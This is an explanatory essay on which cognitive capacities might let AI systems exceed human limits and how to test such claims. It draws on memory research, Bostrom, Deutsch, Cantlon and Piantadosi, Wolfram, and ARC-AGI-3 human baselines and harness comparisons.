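# Cognitive properties that could let artificial minds exceed human limits, and how to measure them

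## The proposed advantages and the basic terms

Human thought has limits that psychologists can measure. People keep only a few items in mind at once, lose their place in long chains of steps, forget and tire, and consider few of the possible answers to a hard problem. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines need not share these limits. Their argument concerns four capacities, meaning limits on what a mind or system can do at one time or over time, rather than its score on one task. The first is active working memory, the information a mind or system can hold, update and use together in one piece of thinking. The second is the length of the dependency chain it can follow, meaning a series of steps that each need the result of an earlier one. The third is temporal continuity, which means keeping and correctly updating goals, facts and commitments over a long period.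 The fourth is search through a space of ideas, the set of concepts, designs, proofs or hypotheses that someone could consider for a problem.

Finding a fault in a very large program strains all four. Suppose a bank's payment system runs to several million lines of code, and about once in a hundred thousand payments it debits a customer twice. The failure appears only under heavy traffic, nobody can reproduce it on demand, and the programmer assigned to it expects to spend several weeks. She can hold only a handful of the program's values in mind at once. She loses earlier results as the chain from the double debit back to its cause grows longer. Over the weeks she tires and forgets what she has already ruled out. She also thinks of very few of the possible causes.

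Experiments on much smaller programs support most of this. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (2021), Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan asked people to work out by hand what short Python programs do. People could remember about seven variables and their values, and they sometimes swapped values between variables. About half of those tracing simple programs started at the last line and worked back through whatever it depended on, much as someone starting from a symptom would. They made more memory errors than people who read from the top, though this difference disappeared when the programs contained functions. Older studies of mental arithmetic, which Crichton and colleagues review, had similar results. In a model that Graham Hitch fitted to his data in 1978, the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rose exponentially with the number of calculations done since.

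The evidence on ideas is thinner but more surprising. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) had 20 developers record their hypotheses while debugging. The developers had about two hypotheses per defect, and having a correct one early strongly predicted success. Offering them possible explanations made them six times more likely to succeed, while telling them where the fault lay did not help. The sixfold figure is rough because there were so few developers, but it suggests that they lacked ideas rather than access to the code. Real faults also tend to involve more than one statement. In the survey of 102 programmers in *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), only 36.2% had fixed their most recent fault by changing a single statement, and finding faults took longer than fixing them.

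Programmers at work can exceed these unaided limits because they have notes, a debugger and colleagues. Crichton et al. barred pen and paper to isolate memory. A machine's abilities depend just as heavily on its surroundings, so it helps to know what each part of the system contributes.

### How language models and agents work

Most of the systems that people now compare with that programmer are built on language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces its output one token at a time. A common word is usually a single token, while a long variable name such as `pendingDebitRetryCount` splits into several. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which adjust each vector based on the others.

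Attention is the operation by which a model weighs earlier tokens and draws information from them. For the token at hand the model computes a query vector q, and for every token up to that point a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight on token j is then

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the model mixes the value vectors in those proportions. When it reaches `balance` on line 900, it can put much of the weight on the line that last changed `balance` and so bring that line's content forward.

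Because the weights add up to one, giving more weight to some tokens leaves less for the others. If a relevant token has a scaled match (the number inside exp) of 5 and every other token scores 0, the relevant token gets about 60% of the weight among a hundred others, but about 1.5% among ten thousand. Real models run many attention operations in every layer, and training can sharpen the scores, so this calculation does not predict how well any particular model will perform. It does give a reason to doubt that a model can use everything it can take in.

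After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The standard design has a fixed number of layers, which caps the serial depth available for each token. Serial depth is the number of computations that have to happen one after another because they cannot run in parallel. Models get around this cap with written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which they write intermediate steps before the answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so a chain of computations can grow far longer than the layers alone would allow, but early mistakes also become input for later steps.

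A language model on its own only produces text. To find the cause of the double debit, it must open files and run tests, so developers put it inside a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The harness gives the model the task and a description of the tools. The model then writes a request in an agreed format, such as a request to run a certain test. The harness runs the test and adds the result to the text, and the model takes the longer text as input and writes its next request. This loop continues until the model writes that the job is finished or the budget runs out. People call a model working in such a loop an agent. Some harnesses also start several copies of the model on different parts of the program, or replace the older part of the record with a summary when the record gets too long. Finding the fault depends on both the model and the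 harness, so a change to either could change the result.

### Three kinds of machine memory

Such an agent has memory in three places. The first is the trained weights, which are numbers set during training. They are different from the attention weights above, which the model computes afresh for each text. The trained weights hold general knowledge of programming languages and common faults, and some passages that the model can reproduce word for word. They can hold information about this bank's code only if the training data included it. Weeks of work on the fault do not change them unless someone trains the model again.

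The context window is the largest amount of text, in tokens, that a language model can take in at once. During the hunt, it holds the instructions, the open files, the test results and the model's written reasoning. In the basic design, attention can reach all of it directly. But the window fills up, and its contents are lost when the session ends unless the harness has saved them elsewhere.

An external store, such as a folder of notes, a database, or the code on disk, holds information outside the context window. It can grow almost without limit and last for years. The model can use an entry only after the harness has copied it back into the context window, so something must first search for it using the right terms.

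Each kind of memory fails in its own way. A model may draw on its weights for a rule that holds in most payment systems but not in this one. It may miss the connection between two relevant lines even when both are in its context window. An intact external store can still mislead an agent through a failure of temporal continuity. For example, the agent notes on day 3 that the retry queue is not at fault, a colleague changes the queue on day 9, and the agent reads its note on day 15 and believes it.

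The three can be compared to a person's long-term memory, working memory and notebook, but the context window is a poor match for working memory. It is more like a very large desk with every page lying open. Active working memory is how much of that material the model can bring together in one piece of thinking, and the size of the context window only sets an upper bound on it.

### From Sotala's list to the DeepMind table

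Lists of the advantages that digital minds might have are older than the systems just described. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) described four groups of possible advantages for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and for uploads, which are hypothetical human minds copied into software. Hardware could give a digital mind more speed and parallel power. The mind could improve its own algorithms, design new mental modules and change its motivations. Its copies could cooperate without conflicts of interest and pass skills to one another. It might also lack human handicaps, such as biases caused by limited computation or by the wish to hold socially useful beliefs.

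Sotala notes that Amdahl's law limits how much extra processors can help. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n). With 95% of the task parallel, a thousand processors make it only about 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still has to happen in order. Diagnosing the payment fault also involves steps that must happen in order, since the programmer often cannot choose the next test before seeing the last result. Sotala suggests that spare parallel power might instead provide "something like a greater working memory equivalent", with more trains of thought under way at once. He cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. These are weak evidence about working memory in a machine of unknown design, and Sotala leaves open how far any of the advantages will materialise.

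He also discusses boredom and fatigue, and describes Carl Shulman's proposal to copy an upload while it is rested, run the copy until it tires, then delete it and start again from the rested snapshot. This avoids fatigue, but each new copy lacks what the previous one learned. Similarly, a new session of a language-model agent starts without fatigue, but it lacks the previous session's findings unless the harness supplies them.

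Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and a mixed entry for reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: ease of editing, ease of copying, shared goals among copies, shared memories, and new mental modules or algorithms. Neurons peak at about 200 signals a second, so Bostrom estimated that anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred operations in sequence, a limit that bears on dependency chains. Processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, but this does not amount to two billion steps of reasoning, because a language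 model uses an enormous number of processor operations to write each token.

In discussing storage, Bostrom warned that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's main memory would be misleading, a warning that later discussion has not always heeded. He claimed only that better hardware would make larger working memories *possible*. Claims in this literature are often about what is possible. For example, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes how the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. These claims may all be true, but they are not evidence about any particular system.

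*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) bases its argument on how thinking works. It says experts do well because practice with good feedback has taught them which cues matter, and because they can mentally simulate the consequences of an action. People differ measurably in this skill. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs had an error score of 0.25 after the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other forecasters and 0.5 for random guessing. A central part of the best amateurs' method was to weigh many factors that could push an outcome either way, which is some evidence that considering more things well helps. The paper also discusses an objection by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that uncertainty builds up as one predicts further ahead, until more computation no longer helps. It replies that such limits exist but that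 nothing shows people are near them.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the most recent list. It examines how AI might develop from roughly median human ability (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. The paper lists six advantages, chosen because each grows with more computing power or better hardware in a way that biology cannot match. It has no separate entry for Sotala's human biases or Bostrom's shared goals, and it treats self-improvement as one of four routes to ASI instead of as an advantage. Its tone also differs from that of the earlier lists, because it can cite existing systems that take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet.

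Genewein and colleagues do not sort their entries by capacity. Set against the four capacities, they come out like this:

| Entry | Capacity it bears on | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Active working memory, indirectly | Whether a model that takes in several books can relate a passage in one to a passage in another |
| Internal processing speed | Dependency chains, through more steps in sequence; search, through more steps side by side | Whether the extra steps are correct |
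| Working memory capacity and memorization | Active working memory | How much of the stored material a model can use together |
| Substrate independence | Temporal continuity, weakly | Whether the state that moves to a new computer is still accurate |
| Lossless replication | Temporal continuity and search | Whether copies explore different ideas or the same ones |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experiences | Temporal continuity and search | Whether one copy can apply what another has learned |

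The working-memory row conflates memorising much of the internet, which depends on the trained weights, with using many facts at once, which depends on what the model can do with the text in its context. A system can memorise a great deal without being able to use many facts at once, just as a person can know a phone book by heart and be bad at mental arithmetic.

Genewein and colleagues qualify the last row by noting that a record of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning to make decisions, because it may not show what caused what. Bostrom had added that minds can swap memories only if they store them in a common format. Agents that run on the same language model usually exchange written notes instead, and these can go out of date, as the note about the retry queue did.

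All six entries begin as properties of hardware or software, and none is yet a cognitive capacity. The bank can put its entire code on one disk (storage), and an agent may be able to load much of it into its context window (intake). The cognitive capacity is the ability to use that code, in this case by noticing that two lines in different files, each harmless alone, together debit a customer twice. A tester can check storage by asking for a line back, but checking use requires a question that nobody can answer from either line alone.

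Taking in more information might do harm. Genewein and colleagues report Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and abstractions *because* they can take in and give out so little compared with what they process internally. The programmer who cannot hold the payment system in her head has to build a simplified picture of it, and that picture may lead her to the fault. A machine without this limit might never need such a picture, and so might never learn to make one. Genewein and colleagues answer that training on human text seems to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough. The dispute is partly testable. If Lawrence is right, a system with a huge context window should do well at looking things up but badly at questions that need a compact model of the whole.

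### The order of work in judging a claim

Suppose a vendor announces that its agent surpasses human programmers at finding faults in large programs because it can keep the whole program in mind. The first step is to clarify the claim. The vendor is saying both that the agent gets better results and that active working memory is the cause, but doesn't specify whether the agent is faster, consists of many copies working together, or thinks better. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

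Genewein and colleagues ask "compared to which humans?" but leave the detailed answer outside their scope. That is reasonable in a survey of possible futures, but someone evaluating a vendor's claim needs the answer. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task under stated conditions. It has to specify whether the programmers know the code, how long they get, and whether they have the debugger and search tools that the harness gives the agent.

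Counting the software faults an AI agent has solved does not isolate the effect of working memory, because the agent could have solved them by other means. A better test varies how many separate pieces of code a programmer or agent has to combine to explain a fault, while keeping the program's length and the number of reasoning steps as constant as possible. If the agent's advantage over people grows with the number of pieces, that supports working memory as the explanation. If the advantage stays the same, it comes from something else.

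The last step is to rule out other explanations for the agent's success. The agent may have remembered the answer because the fault and its repair were public before training. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in the training data. A search tool in the harness may have found the two lines. Or the agent may have made fifty attempts and let an automatic test pick the one that worked. Success would then come from searching well and having a good verifier, a procedure that decides whether a candidate answer is correct, and would be no evidence that the agent kept the whole program in mind. One way to separate these explanations is to run the agent again on newly written faults, with the search tool switched off and only one attempt allowed.

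## Deciding what kind of superiority is claimed

A vendor who says that its agent surpasses human programmers could mean that the agent does the same work faster, that it can handle more of the program at once, or that it has ideas about the program that no person could have. These claims need different evidence. Timing correct fixes to a set of faults is enough to show speed. Showing that the agent handles more at once requires the test described above, which varies how many pieces have to be combined. People still disagree about whether there could be evidence that an agent has ideas no person could have.

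### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's speed, collective and quality superintelligence are close to these claims but don't match them exactly. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives Bostrom's definition of the speed form as a system that "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster". *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, defines the collective form as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines the quality form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent".

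That last phrase does not specify anything a tester could measure. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, more usefully describes a quality superintelligence as one that can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage *in practice*, whether or not it is better or faster at the things people already do. Bostrom compares this to the gap between people and other animals.

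Handling more at once falls between the collective and quality forms. Fifty copies of an agent, each reading a different part of the bank's code, would have a collective advantage. A single system that reasons about all fifty parts together would have a quality advantage only if people couldn't get the same result with notes and more time.

Bostrom also separates direct reach, the tasks a system can do as it stands, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after building better systems. He thinks the three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A bank that wants its payment fault fixed this month needs a system whose direct reach includes that task.

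The case for speed usually starts from hardware. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that a transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If imitating one neural signal took a thousand switches in a row, the transistor could still do it a million times a second, which is 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. The calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, and it assumes that someone knows which computation to run. The evidence for a working system's speed is the time it takes on tasks that it completes as accurately as people do. Some of that time isn't spent thinking. Genewein and colleagues point out that thinking of an experiment faster doesn't speed up its chemical reactions. Similarly, an agent that suspects the retry queue is at fault has to wait for heavy traffic to check, just as the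 programmer does.

Adding minds improves performance less reliably than speeding one up. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs a task that can be split into parts, and its members lose time communicating. A single fast mind could also try, in turn, the various approaches a group would bring. Companies have the same weakness as other groups. Over several months a shop can design better security procedures than any one employee could, but it responds to a thief no faster than the employee at the door.

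Genewein and colleagues set a standard for superintelligence that combines the forms of superiority. The system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system might meet that standard through speed and numbers alone. It would then be superhuman by any practical measure, though people might still be able to follow all of its reasoning.

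### Storing more and relating more

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Increasing the number of items a system stores 25-fold, from 4 to 100, therefore increases the number of possible pairwise relations 825-fold, from 6 to 4,950. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 4 to 161,700.

Suppose the programmer copies 100 lines of code onto cards and needs a minute to judge whether two lines could together cause the double debit. Checking six pairs takes her six minutes, but checking all 4,950 pairs takes 82.5 hours, or about two working weeks. If the fault needs three lines in combination, checking every trio at the same rate takes almost 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Storage isn't the difficulty, because the cards hold all 100 lines perfectly.

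In practice, she would sort the cards into ten groups of ten, according to what the lines do. Checking the 45 pairs inside each group and then the 45 pairs of groups takes 495 checks, a tenth of the original number. She saves this time through abstraction, by treating each group as one thing. The same shortcut could hide the fault if the two lines that cause it are in different groups and neither group's summary shows a problem.

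A language model's attention computes a match score between each token and every earlier one, so in a sense it covers all the pairs, but a match score is far from a judgement that two lines conflict. A section below covers experiments on relational complexity, which test how many things people can relate in a single step.

### The universal explainer argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch denies that any mind could have thoughts that people could never have. His argument draws on the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough memory and time. A person with enough paper and time can also carry out the steps of any program. So if another mind works by computation, people could in principle reproduce whatever it does.

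Deutsch also argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained, because when existing concepts fall short they can invent new ones, criticise them and build on what survives. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people can make up for both with computers, as they already do with writing. If some things were still beyond them, he thinks, part of the world would have no explanation. On this account, a system becomes universal in a single step. For example, ten digits and the rule of place value are enough to write every whole number, so a better notation could only be more convenient.

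The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. A clerk who works through a chess program by hand will play strong chess without understanding any of the plans behind the moves. Deutsch's claim about explanation is meant to justify this step, but he accepts that nobody yet knows how human creativity works. Without that knowledge, we can't inspect a person, a chimpanzee or a machine and establish whether it is a universal explainer. His number analogy is also flawed, because a notation that can write every whole number may be unable to write fractions.

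People also differ. If universality is all or nothing, there should be a level of ability below which a person lacks it, but nobody has found one. If it comes in degrees, another mind could have more of it than any human. A defender of human universality can answer that people differ much more in knowledge and interest than in what they could eventually understand.

The most important objection here is that notes can store the parts of an idea, but a person has to hold those parts in mind together to see how they relate. If twenty parts all interact and no grouping simplifies them, a person might check every part and never see why the whole idea holds. Defenders of Deutsch's view can reply that people create new concepts for this purpose, each standing for several parts.

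Pen and paper certainly help in small cases. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, by Cantlon and Piantadosi, gives "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" as an example of nesting that defeats most people. The sentence is easy when broken into pieces: the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. The dispute, in this small case, is whether a reader who has seen the pieces understands the original sentence or only knows what it must mean.

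In the interview *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), the AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer rejects the idea of a general intelligence and says there is no single scale on which to rank minds. Ants cope with extreme climates and chemical environments that people handle badly, and human intelligence suits a social world that keeps changing. But he also thinks people are distinctive in continually inventing cognitive tools, such as language and mathematics, which is the same ability Deutsch relies on.

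### What notes and unlimited time should do

The two sides predict different results for the following experiment. Participants get an unfamiliar system with n interacting parts, complete notes on it and as much time as they want, and then say what would happen if one part changed. If people are universal explainers, participants should need more time as n grows, but those who keep working should answer correctly. If some ideas require holding more parts in mind at once than people can, accuracy should drop beyond some value of n and stay low however long participants work, even though they can answer questions about each part from their notes.

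No experiment can give anyone unlimited time, so when a person fails, a defender of Deutsch can always say that another year would have been enough. A success is ambiguous too, because the person may have followed a procedure as mechanically as the clerk with the chess program. Asking for an explanation that carries over to new cases would help to detect that. To address the time limit, a tester can at least compare accuracy after an hour, a day and a week at several values of n. If accuracy is still rising after a week, that fits Deutsch's view, while a plateau would count against it without refuting it.

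The material has to be unfamiliar because what counts as one part depends on what a person already knows. An experienced payments programmer may treat "retry with the same transaction number" as a single idea, while a newcomer has to keep track of five separate ones.

Bostrom's definition of quality still applies under either result, because it concerns what people can do in practice. According to Deutsch, an idea that would take a person 500 years to work out with notes is within human reach, but nobody could reach it in practice if they had less time than that. The next section gives the rules on tools and time that make such a comparison fair.

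### Human uniqueness as extra capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a gain in capacity once produced a new kind of thought, in human evolution. They think a general increase in information capacity is enough to explain human uniqueness, while many theories attribute it to one special adaptation, such as reasoning about other minds or nesting phrases inside phrases. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its subsystems, such as memory, attention and learning.

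Their theory predicts that other animals will partly succeed at tasks supposedly unique to humans, and that people will do measurably better even on very simple ones. The studies they review fit both predictions. To reach 90% accuracy at picking the odd one out of three objects, monkeys needed 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208, and children aged three to five about 200. Baboons could reliably repeat sequences of three or four locations, while people managed up to six. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" could judge whether one relation matched another.

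In one study, a child and a bonobo had similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's began and ended at 1.15. But species differ in much besides capacity, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that researchers have yet to test whether capacity is the cause.

Their third prediction, that a small gain in capacity can produce a new ability, matters most for machines. They support it with a computer model that looks for the shortest program able to generate a sequence. Someone who has seen only AB or ABA cannot see the repetition that is obvious in ABAB. For sequences shorter than about four or five items, the shortest program is generally no shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. With slightly more memory, the learner can begin to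 find rules. The model demonstrates the prediction clearly, but adult humans have already passed the threshold it finds, and it gives no reason to expect another just above human capacity.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also appeal to theorems about computers. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n) as its input length n increases, it can recognise only the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of memory states could, so it cannot handle nesting of unlimited depth. Computers can solve more problems when they are allowed more memory for a given input size, a result known as the space hierarchy theorem.

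These results support Deutsch's position at least as much as his critics'. A brain does not grow with the length of its input, so on a strict reading an unaided person is on the same side of the line as a chimpanzee. An unlimited supply of paper would move the person to the other side. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a way of putting information capacity outside the head.

### Larger brains

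Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, asks what a brain with 100 trillion neurons might do that a human brain, with about 100 billion, cannot. He argues that much of the world is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only general way to find out what a system will do is to run it step by step. Brains survive by finding exceptions, where regularities let them predict an outcome without running every step. Useful concepts capture these regularities, and a larger brain could hold more such concepts. It might use millions of words, compared with about 30,000 common words in human languages. Its sentences would then need less nesting and be quicker to communicate, but they would be harder to adjust for shades of meaning, and the vocabulary would take longer to learn. With a larger working memory, it could also follow more deeply nested sentences.

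Wolfram expects such a mind to draw analogies between fields that no single person can master, such as applying an idea from relativity to evolutionary biology. He also thinks it could control more things at once, noting that people learned to fly helicopters but couldn't fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the flying.

Most of this is a matter of degree. Wolfram finds that once he understands higher abstractions, their structure seldom seems different, and that programming ideas which used to look abstruse now "just take education". Deutsch could agree with that, but Wolfram also suspects that there are some networks of abstractions that only a sufficiently able brain can navigate. He adds that every brain-like system has a limit, however large it is, because none can find a shortcut through irreducible computation. Adding neurons alone would still leave a mind with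 a single thread of thought, and following several threads that branch and merge would require a different design.

The essay is speculative, and Wolfram offers no experiments to support these predictions. His most concrete example, the quadcopter, may show only an advantage in speed. Flight controllers are simple devices that correct each motor many times a second, so a pilot's slow reactions may have been a bigger obstacle than the size of the pilot's brain.

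Genewein and colleagues describe a more sceptical possibility, the *abstraction barrier*. Systems that learn mainly from human writing inherit human concepts, and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. They think it very unlikely that a model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, the superiority of such systems might come entirely from speed and memory. This is an intuition, since nobody has run the experiment at that scale, and there is far too little text from before Newton to do so. A later cut-off date and a smaller discovery would make the experiment feasible.

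### When narrow limits help

Lawrence argues that people abstract because they communicate so slowly. His argument depends on what Genewein and colleagues report he calls the embodiment factor, which is internal processing capacity divided by the rate of input and output. People have a high ratio and machines a low one. For example, if two systems each perform a million internal operations a second, but one can exchange 10 units of information a second and the other 100,000, their ratios are 100,000 and 10. The slower communicator has to choose what to pass on and needs concepts that pack a lot into each unit, while the faster one can send nearly everything without compressing it.

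A low ratio removes one pressure to abstract, but others may remain. Wolfram reports that something like concepts readily emerges when researchers train neural networks to pass data through a bottleneck that imitates communication between minds, although it is still unclear how grammar might arise. That supports Lawrence's mechanism, and it suggests that engineers can build a narrow channel into a system with an enormous memory. In the rule-learning model, however, too little memory also hinders abstraction, since a learner that can hold only three items finds almost nothing to abstract from. Cantlon and Piantadosi think large neural networks probably need to be able to memorise in order to extract deeper regularities.

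The Japanese primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa makes a biological version of the argument. In experiments he and Sana Inoue published in 2007, numerals appeared briefly on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. When five numerals were shown for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was right in about 80% of trials, compared with about 40% for university students. In his cognitive trade-off hypothesis, Matsuzawa proposes that human ancestors had a similar memory for what they had just seen, but lost it as the brain devoted more of its capacity to language.

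But Ayumu had practised and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people matched him after practice, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson found that two trained students clearly beat him. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that practised for a year in four 50-trial sessions a week, or roughly 10,000 trials. With six numerals they still scored only 65%, against 80% for people, and with five they were generally within the human range. In a game of matching pairs of face-down cards, chimpanzees and macaques could track fewer than four cards, while people could track 12.

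The chimpanzee evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that people exchanged memory for abstraction. Even if apes did show such a trade-off, it would apply to brains that have to fit inside a skull. Engineers can add memory to a machine without reducing its other capacities, so the worry for machines is Lawrence's, that a system with ample memory may never have to learn to summarise.

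## Setting the human comparison

Ayumu the chimpanzee beat university students who had never practised his task but lost to two people who had. Whether a machine outperforms humans can likewise depend on how the comparison is set up. No one can judge the vendor's claim that its agent surpasses human programmers until the vendor says who the programmers were, how long they had, how much they had practised, which tools they could use and what they earned. The vendor also has to say whether it tested a language model alone or a model in a harness.

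ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, shows how much these choices matter, because its makers have published most of the choices they made. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI systems, released it in March 2026. Each game is turn-based, uses a 64 by 64 grid and comes without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and how to win by seeing the effects of their own actions. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays the games, counts 25 public games, 55 held back by ARC Prize for its own evaluations and 55 reserved for a competition.

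### Which people

People can solve 100% of the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). This figure doesn't describe a typical person. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for such games, reports that ten members of the public tried each game for the first time, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished every level on their own. A game therefore counts as solvable by humans even if eight of the ten people failed to finish it.

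A score of 100% doesn't describe a typical person either. For each level, ARC Prize sets the human baseline at the median number of actions among only the players who finished it. The penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, because one of its models had just done badly on the test. But this scoring method is bound to put the average person well below 100%, since roughly half of those who finish a level need more actions than the median and those who don't finish get no credit for it.

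Other tests define "human" differently, and *VISTA* alone uses three quite different groups for comparison. For ARC-AGI-3, it uses ARC Prize's 486 testers from the general public. For a second set of games, it uses the median score of people from a pool of 106 recruited online. For a set of visual puzzles, it uses the average accuracy of 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree.

Definitions of human-level AI also differ in which people they compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single well-educated adult and excludes the pooled knowledge of all such adults. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes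 the whole world population.

None of these would help the bank much. Most adults can't read code, so any working agent would beat the average adult at finding the payment fault. To decide whether to use the agent, the bank should compare it with programmers who already know the system. For a claim that something is beyond human capacity, the right comparison is the best individual anyone can find, because if even one person can relate twenty interacting parts in her head, humans can do it. An agent that runs as fifty copies should be compared with a team.

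### Time, practice, tools and pay

The human testers who played ARC-AGI-3 had 90 minutes for a series of games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, staff asked them to wrap up a game after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. They had one attempt at each game and couldn't go back to levels they had completed.

ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so an agent can write pages of reasoning before each move without lowering its score. The score is a sensible measure of how much experience of a game a player needs, but it doesn't hold thinking time constant. A person who could think for an hour between moves might also need fewer moves. For the payment fault, it would be fairer to report results at several time limits than at one, since an agent that outperforms a person when both have an hour may do worse when both have a week.

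How much practice to allow depends on the claim. ARC Prize tests how well players learn something new, so nobody should have seen the games before. In a test of how much someone can hold in mind, people who are still getting used to the task will score below their real limit, as Ayumu's first human opponents did, so it makes sense to let them practise until they stop improving. For a machine, training on similar tasks is a form of practice, and the vendor may not disclose it.

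ARC Prize's testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code. Burnell and colleagues would give people the same tools, instructions and response format as the machine. If the vendor's agent has a debugger and a search tool, the programmers should have them too. Taking the tools away from both sides would also be fair, but the test would then measure unaided memory rather than who fixes more faults.

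Pay affects how hard people try. The ARC-AGI-3 testers received $115 to $140 for attending and only $5 for each game they solved, and a few clicked through the games with little effort. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* adds that nobody mentioned AI testing to them, which removes one reason to try unusually hard or to give up. A vendor who pays programmers a flat fee to look for somebody else's bug should expect less effort than a bank gets from staff whose jobs depend on finding it.

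Pay also complicates comparisons of cost, because whether people or machines are cheaper depends heavily on which costs the comparison includes. ARC Prize puts the human cost at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, but it prices the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain at less than a tenth of a cent per game. The best run by GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 held-back games. On the previous test in the series, the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* compares $1.90 per task for GPT-5.2 with $5 per task for people, who also received a show-up fee of $115 to $150.

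### The model alone or with its harness

On the day Astra began to roll out, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the held-back games, 62.7% and 99.9%, from different harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

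The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning the model was set to do. ARC Prize's full results separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness adds about 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The amount of reasoning hardly affects scores with the Provider Adapter. It affects them a great deal with the Standard harness, but more reasoning doesn't always help there, since Astra did worse at low effort than at none.

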